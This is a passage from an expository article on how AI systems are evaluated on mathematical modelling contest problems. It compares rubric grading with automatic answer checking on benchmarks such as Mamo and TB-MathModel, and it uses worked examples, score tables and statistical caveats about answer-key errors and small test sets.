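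The models are also old. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has since become much better at running and repairing code. The finding that larger Qwen models were no better at execution does not show that newer models trained to work as agents would have the same weakness. Contest results for newer models, including those in *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), come later.

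Finally, the study's subtitle suggests a comparison with human experts, but the study gives no scores for human-written reports. The experts only graded reports. A medal-winning team would presumably score higher than 2 or 3 out of 10 for code, though it might not if it had left its programs out of the report.

### One report, two verdicts

ModelingBench suggests that the best system is close to prize-winning human teams, and MM-Bench suggests that it outperforms them. The postgraduate study suggests that models can't complete the task. Some of the disagreement arises because the postgraduate problems are harder and ModelingAgent had tools and a critic.

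The choice of rubric can produce such a disagreement even when the report is the same. Liu, Huang and colleagues scored one report on the radar problem in both ways. For the problem-specific criteria, the table shows the average over the four subtasks:

| Generic rubric | Score | Problem-specific criteria | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem analysis | 8.5 | Problem identification | 8.1 |
| Modelling rigour | 8.5 | Problem formulation | 7.9 |
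| Practicality and soundness | 9.0 | Assumption development | 7.9 |
| Results and bias | 8.5 | Model construction | 8.5 |
| | | Model solving | 5.0 |
| | | Code implementation | 1.3 |
| | | Result analysis | 2.9 |
| Average | 8.6 | Average | 5.9 |

The report describes advanced tracking methods in fluent technical language, but its code doesn't work and it includes no tests of the methods on the data. The first four stages average 8.1, close to the generic score, so the last three account for most of the difference. In this case, the generic rubric seems to have measured the understanding of the problem and the description of a solution. The researchers chose the example to illustrate their argument, so the difference is probably larger than usual.

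The grade depends on the weights as well as the headings. In ModelingJudge, the quality of the implementation is one of five aspects of the modelling score, which is one of six scores in the average. A report that gets zero for implementation and full marks for everything else therefore loses only 100 ÷ 5 ÷ 6, or about 3.3 points out of 100. If the seven stages of the postgraduate study count equally, a zero for code lowers the grade by 100 ÷ 7, or about 14.3 points. Code that doesn't run usually lowers the marks for result analysis too.

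With a rubric that depends so heavily on details, a report can lose many marks for using unexpected methods. One report on predicting the properties of molecules used different statistical methods from those the problem prescribed. It scored between 8.5 and 9.5 under every heading of the generic rubric, but under the problem-specific criteria one subtask scored only 0.5 for model construction. The low mark is fair if the methods were required, as they apparently were here. But modelling problems usually allow several good approaches, and if the criteria were drafted with one solution in mind, a team could lose marks for finding a better one. Experts who check such criteria should look for this risk in particular.

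Which kind of rubric is right depends on the purpose. Someone who wants ideas for tackling a problem may do well with a system that scores 8 for the early stages and 2 for code. A council about to buy 12 defibrillators needs numbers that somebody has calculated and checked, so a high average score would mislead it if the code were broken.

The most useful next experiment would be to grade prize-winning human reports with the problem-specific criteria. If the reports scored well for code and result analysis, the gap between people and models would be real. If they also scored 2 or 3, the criteria would be measuring what people choose to include, and graders would have to run the code to find out who had done the work.

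## Mathematical modelling: checking the numbers

Someone who only reads a modelling report can't tell whether its numbers are right. To check them, a tester can require the system to submit its answer in a format that a program can score. Fluent writing can't raise that score, and repeating the check takes almost no effort. But much of a modelling report doesn't fit such a format, so the program can't check it.

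### A solver in place of a grader

*LLMs for Mathematical Modeling* (Huang, Shen et al., 2024) introduced Mamo, a benchmark of 1,209 word problems. In 346, the model has to describe how something changes over time. In the other 863, it has to find the best possible result within certain limits, such as the highest profit a factory can make with the materials it has. These come in an easy set of 652 and a complex set of 211.

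The model only has to write the equations in a standard format, and a program called a solver then solves them. The result counts as correct if it is within 0.01% of the stored answer or differs from it by less than 0.01. The 0.01 limit is smaller if the stored answer has three or more decimal places.

One example problem is to find how far a car travels in 5 seconds if it starts from rest and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. One model might write an equation for the car's position and another an equation for its speed. Both lead to 12.5 metres, so nobody has to work out whether the equations are equivalent. A typing error could make correct equations fail, so Huang and colleagues also reported scores after a language model had repaired the syntax. The repairs hardly changed the ranking.

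Mamo omits the beginning and the end of the modelling cycle. A Mamo version of the defibrillator problem would list the possible sites, state how many residents each one serves, and ask for the largest number of residents that 12 defibrillators can reach. The distance a passer-by can run would already be decided, and nobody would check the plan against the town. For some questions, the team reversed the usual order by generating equations with random numbers, computing the answer, and then having GPT-4 write a real-life story around them.

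The best reported score on the complex set rose from about 36% in 2024 to 85.8% in the 2026 survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, which also gives a best result of 96% on the easy set. The survey estimates that at least 20% of the complex set's reference answers contain errors. If all these errors changed the final number, a perfect system would score no more than 80%. So either many of them don't, or the 85.8% comes partly from models repeating mistakes in the answer key or from a corrected version of the test.

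Faulty answers are common in this kind of benchmark. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) found error rates above 15% in every test it examined except Mamo's easy set, and 54% in IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems. *OptiMind* (2025), whose team spent a month on expert review, found errors in 50% of IndustryOR. Researchers have since corrected Mamo's complex set, so scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) uses a corrected version with 203 problems instead of 211.

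### Right numbers from wrong equations

A matching number doesn't prove that the equations are right. *OptArgus* (2026) gives the example of a model that turns "exactly two" into "at most two". Suppose the council must install exactly 12 defibrillators, and a model writes "at most 12". An extra defibrillator never reduces the number of residents covered, so both versions give the same maximum. If the council adds a maintenance cost for each defibrillator, the solution to the looser version may be only nine.

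Larger mistakes can also leave the number unchanged. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) describes a model that found the optimal value for an aircraft assignment problem although it had identified only half of the constraints correctly. The missing constraints presumably made no difference with those data.

Correct answers with wrong equations may be rare. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three experts read the equations behind 120 answers that matched the reference value and found 3 (2.5%) structurally wrong. The result covers one specialised kind of problem, but matching the reference value seems a reasonable test of the equations when the problem is well defined. Contest problems are not well defined, so they are much harder to check.

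### TB-MathModel, from problem to score

*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* applies automatic checking to complete contest problems. The benchmark, TB-MathModel for short, has 18 of them: problems A, B and C from the Chinese undergraduate contest CUMCM and from COMAP's American contest MCM, for each year from 2023 to 2025. Each task goes through four steps:

1. The agent starts in a container, a sealed-off computing environment, with the original problem, its data files and its figures. It can write and run code but has no internet access, and it has four hours.
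2. It writes one structured answer file with named fields, such as the recommended number of visitors per day. It sees the names of all the fields but isn't told which ones count.
3. A program compares the fields that count with the numbers in prize-winning student papers.
4. The program also checks whether the answer is possible. If it isn't, the task scores zero.

Between two and six fields count in each task, all of them from the contest's final question. The researchers collected 99 prize-winning papers and could use 94. Some of the others gave their result only in a chart. A task has between 1 and 18 papers, with a median of 4, and each paper has one vote:

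> task score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of papers, and s₁ is the agent's score against the first paper, counting only the fields that paper reports. The overall score is the average over the 18 tasks.

Scoring answers only by how close they are to the prize-winning paper's would penalize improvements. If the paper's plan covers 60% of a town's residents, a plan that covers 58% would score higher than one that covers 75%. The scoring therefore takes into account whether higher or lower values are better for each field, and any answer that equals or beats the paper's gets full marks. Closeness determines the score only where neither direction is better, as with the thickness of a silicon carbide layer.

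Suppose three papers on the defibrillator problem report coverage of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the agent reports 75%. It beats the first two papers, so it scores 1 against each. If it scores 0.9 against the third, which it falls slightly short of, its task score is (1 + 1 + 0.9) ÷ 3, or about 0.97.

A weakness of this rule is that the agent reports its own coverage. The team that forgot the return trip would claim four times its plan's real coverage, and the rule would reward it for beating every paper. Results on the crop-planting problem suggest that this is a practical concern. The researchers calculated a maximum profit of 58.7 million yuan under one set of rules. GPT-5.5 reported 66.5 million (13% more) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported 70.4 million (20% more). Each model must have broken a rule or assumed different ones, but the profit figures don't show which.

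### Checking that an answer is possible

The check in the fourth step is meant to catch impossible answers. It tests, for example, whether probabilities lie between 0 and 1, whether the parts add up to the whole, and whether the answer stays within the problem's stated limits. One problem is to design a field of mirrors that direct sunlight onto a tower. The field must have a rated power of at least 60 megawatts, and the mirrors must stand between 2 and 6 metres high. The researchers gave seven answers a zero across all the models, and four of those were on this problem.

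The checking program could contain mistakes, so the researchers also restated its checks as 624 small theorems in Lean. Nearly half of the theorems, 302, belong to a single problem about lampreys, and most are as simple as "this number lies between 0 and 1". They confirm that the reported numbers obey the stated limits, but not that the numbers are true. The researchers acknowledge that neither check can establish whether the mirrors would produce 60 megawatts.

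A program can check more if the answer file contains the plan as well as the result. Given the positions of 12 defibrillators and a map, it could compute the coverage itself instead of relying on the team's claim. The researchers ran this kind of check on a smoke-screen problem, and one plan failed. Asking for enough detail to repeat the calculation would probably improve the benchmark more than further proofs would.

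### Results for seven models

Each model attempted all 18 problems three times:

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation across three runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.58% | 2.93 | $246.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.11% | 1.33 | $272.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.81% | 1.25 | $2.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.75% | 1.55 | $99.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.23% | 1.12 | $23.26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.78% | 1.30 | $28.15 |
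| Qwen3.8 Flash | 52.66% | 1.17 | $8.30 |

DeepSeek's model came within five points of the leader at about a hundredth of the cost. More computing didn't always help, as the model's score fell to 48.11% at its maximum reasoning effort.

DeepSeek's model scored between 59.81% and 59.88% in four different agent products, so the software around the model seemed to make no difference. In AlphaEval, by contrast, the product mattered about as much as the field of work. The four scores are suspiciously close. When runs vary by more than a point, two averages of three independent runs would typically differ by about a point even if the products were equally good.

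Scores vary far more between the contests than between the models. Astra averaged 82.9% on the Chinese problems and 46.2% on the American ones, and the other models with separate results show a similar gap. The Chinese problems tend to end in a well-defined number, while the American ones leave more for the team to decide, so the American scores depend more on how the prize-winning teams happened to set up the problem.

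### The dragon that moved too fast

The bench dragon is a traditional performance from southern China. *Cyber–Physical Revitalization of Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2025) describes how dancers carry wooden planks joined end to end, coil inwards in a spiral and then unwind. In the 2024 Chinese contest, the last question about the dragon was how fast its head can move if no handle along its body may exceed 2 metres per second.

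The handles move at different speeds because the dragon bends as it turns, but if the head goes twice as fast, so does every handle. A team therefore only has to find the highest ratio of a handle's speed to the head's and divide 2 by it.

The prize-winning paper used as the reference sampled the dragon's motion once per second. The highest ratio of handle speed to head speed it found was 1.422, which gives a head speed of 2 ÷ 1.422, or 1.406 metres per second. But the ratio actually peaks at 1.605, at 14.48 seconds, between two samples. At the paper's head speed, that handle would move at 1.406 × 1.605 = 2.257 metres per second, 13% over the limit of 2. The correct head speed is 2 ÷ 1.605, or 1.246 metres per second.

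Twelve models had given 1.246 and scored 49.82% on the task, while two had given the paper's value and scored 100%. Those two may also have sampled whole seconds, or they may have seen the paper's answer in their training data, which a container without internet access can't prevent. The researchers then corrected the reference.

They credit the discovery to their check that the head speed times the ratio equals 2. But the paper's two numbers pass that check, since 1.406 × 1.422 is also about 2. The error appears only when someone recalculates the ratio at finer time steps. A consistency check can't find a mistake that affects both numbers in the same way, so it would not have caught the defibrillator team's mistake either.

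Even after the correction, all four models with published results for this task score 83.4% on it, most likely because some of the other prize-winning papers also give a different speed and still count toward the average. Averaging over papers reduces the effect of one team's odd choices, but it also lowers the score for a right answer when some of the papers are wrong.

The right speed also depends on the path. A Chinese journal article on the same dance, *民俗活动“板凳龙”行进状态建模与路径优化研究*, first shortens the turn to about 11.8 metres and then finds a limit of 0.967 metres per second. That limit may be just as correct for that path, but it would look like a serious error compared with 1.246.

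### Momentum in tennis

No such calculation settles the tennis problem. In the 2023 Wimbledon final, Novak Djokovic won the first set 6–1 and lost the third 1–6. COMAP's *Momentum in Tennis* (2024) notes that people often attribute such swings to momentum. In COMAP's *Problem C* (2024), a coach suspects that the swings are random, and the teams have to assess this claim using match data.

Ten of the 11 prize-winning papers conclude that momentum is real. The eleventh, which the researchers had originally used as the only reference, concludes that it isn't. Under the averaging formula, a model that agrees with the majority scores 10 ÷ 11, or 0.909, which is the highest possible score. A model that agrees with the original reference scores 1 ÷ 11, or 0.091.

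Astra and Fable 5.1 both average 36.4% on this task. A model gets that score if it matches the majority verdict in one run and the minority verdict in two: (90.9 + 9.1 + 9.1) ÷ 3 = 36.4. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model average 9.1%, so they apparently matched the minority verdict every time. The verdict seems to depend on which statistical test a model uses, and the score doesn't show whether that test was appropriate. Ten prize-winning papers don't prove that momentum exists either, since contest judges reward the whole report and not just its verdict.

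The researchers say they exclude tasks with such a split from headline rankings, but Astra's 64.58% includes this one. Without it, the scores would be about 66.2% for Astra, 64.7% for Fable 5.1 and 62.8% for DeepSeek's model. The order would stay the same, but Astra's lead over DeepSeek's model would shrink from 4.8 points to 3.5.

### Low scores that come from units

One of the American problems is about limiting tourism in Juneau, Alaska, and its answer file has a field for a "sustainability score". The score is 1.007 in the reference paper, 0.900 in GPT-5.5's answer, 0.706 in the DeepSeek model's and 79.1 in Fable 5.1's. Fable's score is on a scale from 0 to 100, as noted in its file. This was not a mistake, because the instructions gave the field's name and type but no range.

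Other problems have similar mismatches. In the lamprey problem, some papers give a host fish index of around 1,080, while models give a number between 0 and 1. In the problem about land use in the Maasai Mara, the reference divides the area into a 6 by 6 grid of squares, while the models use hundreds. When the researchers dropped measures that couldn't be compared, every model's score rose, by between 0.05 and 2.62 points. They recommend that the instructions state the range and unit of each field, which would be better than guessing the scale afterwards.

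Astra's 46.2% on the American problems therefore reflects a mix of poor answers, unusual units and reasonable choices that the prize-winning teams didn't make, so it isn't the share of problems Astra got right. On Juneau, the four models with published results all score 42.9%. Yet in the example answers, GPT-5.5 would admit 20,000 visitors a day with a $20 fee, while Fable would admit 14,000 with a $30 fee. That difference would matter to a city, but it seems to have had little effect on the score.

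Scoring each prize-winning paper against the others would make the models' scores easier to interpret. If the human winners also averaged around 46% on the American problems, the models would be about as close to the winners as the winners are to each other. If the winners averaged 80%, the models' low scores would be much better evidence of weak modelling.

### How much 18 problems can resolve

With 18 problems, each is worth up to 5.6 points of the total. Astra's lead over DeepSeek's model is 4.8 points, less than one problem can be worth. *EvoOptiGraph* (2026) also warns about the small size of ComplexOR, an optimisation benchmark with 18 items, and recommends reading its scores alongside those of larger tests.

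The standard deviations in the table come from repeats of the same 18 problems, so they don't show how much the scores would vary with different problems. Astra did better than DeepSeek's model on eight problems, worse on five and equally well on five. Comparing the two problem by problem gives a standard error of about 4.1 points for the difference, so Astra's lead could easily be due to the choice of problems. On five of the 18 problems, all four models with published results got the same score, so those problems can't separate them.

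Larger gaps are more reliable. Astra is 12 points ahead of Qwen3.8 Flash, which is nearly three standard errors if the scores vary about as much as in the other comparison. The 37-point difference between Astra's results in the two contests is nearly four times its standard error. The benchmark can therefore distinguish strong models from weak ones and easy kinds of problem from hard ones. A company deciding whether Astra is worth a hundred times the price of DeepSeek's model would need to test them on more problems, preferably its own.

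### Assumptions, argument and writing

The agent is instructed to report its modelling decisions, its conclusions and an analysis of how uncertain the results are. None of this affects the score unless it appears in one of the 60 numeric fields, and earlier questions in the contest problem don't count. In the tennis problem, COMAP also asks for a model of which player is performing better at any moment and a chart that shows it, but an agent could leave out both without losing points.

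Assumptions affect the score only by changing the final number. A bad assumption usually moves that number away from those in the papers, but so does a good one that no other team made. For example, the defibrillator team would lose marks for being more careful if it assumed that older people run more slowly and therefore reported lower coverage than the prize winners.

TB-MathModel and the rubrics for grading reports therefore fail in opposite ways. The radar report with fluent methods and broken code did well on a generic rubric, whereas TB-MathModel gives zero to an agent whose code produces no answer file. But on TB-MathModel, an agent that finds the right speed for the dragon and can't explain how would score as well as one that can. For a town council, a program should recompute the coverage from the 12 positions, and a person should read the assumptions and ask whether the railway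 station is open at night.
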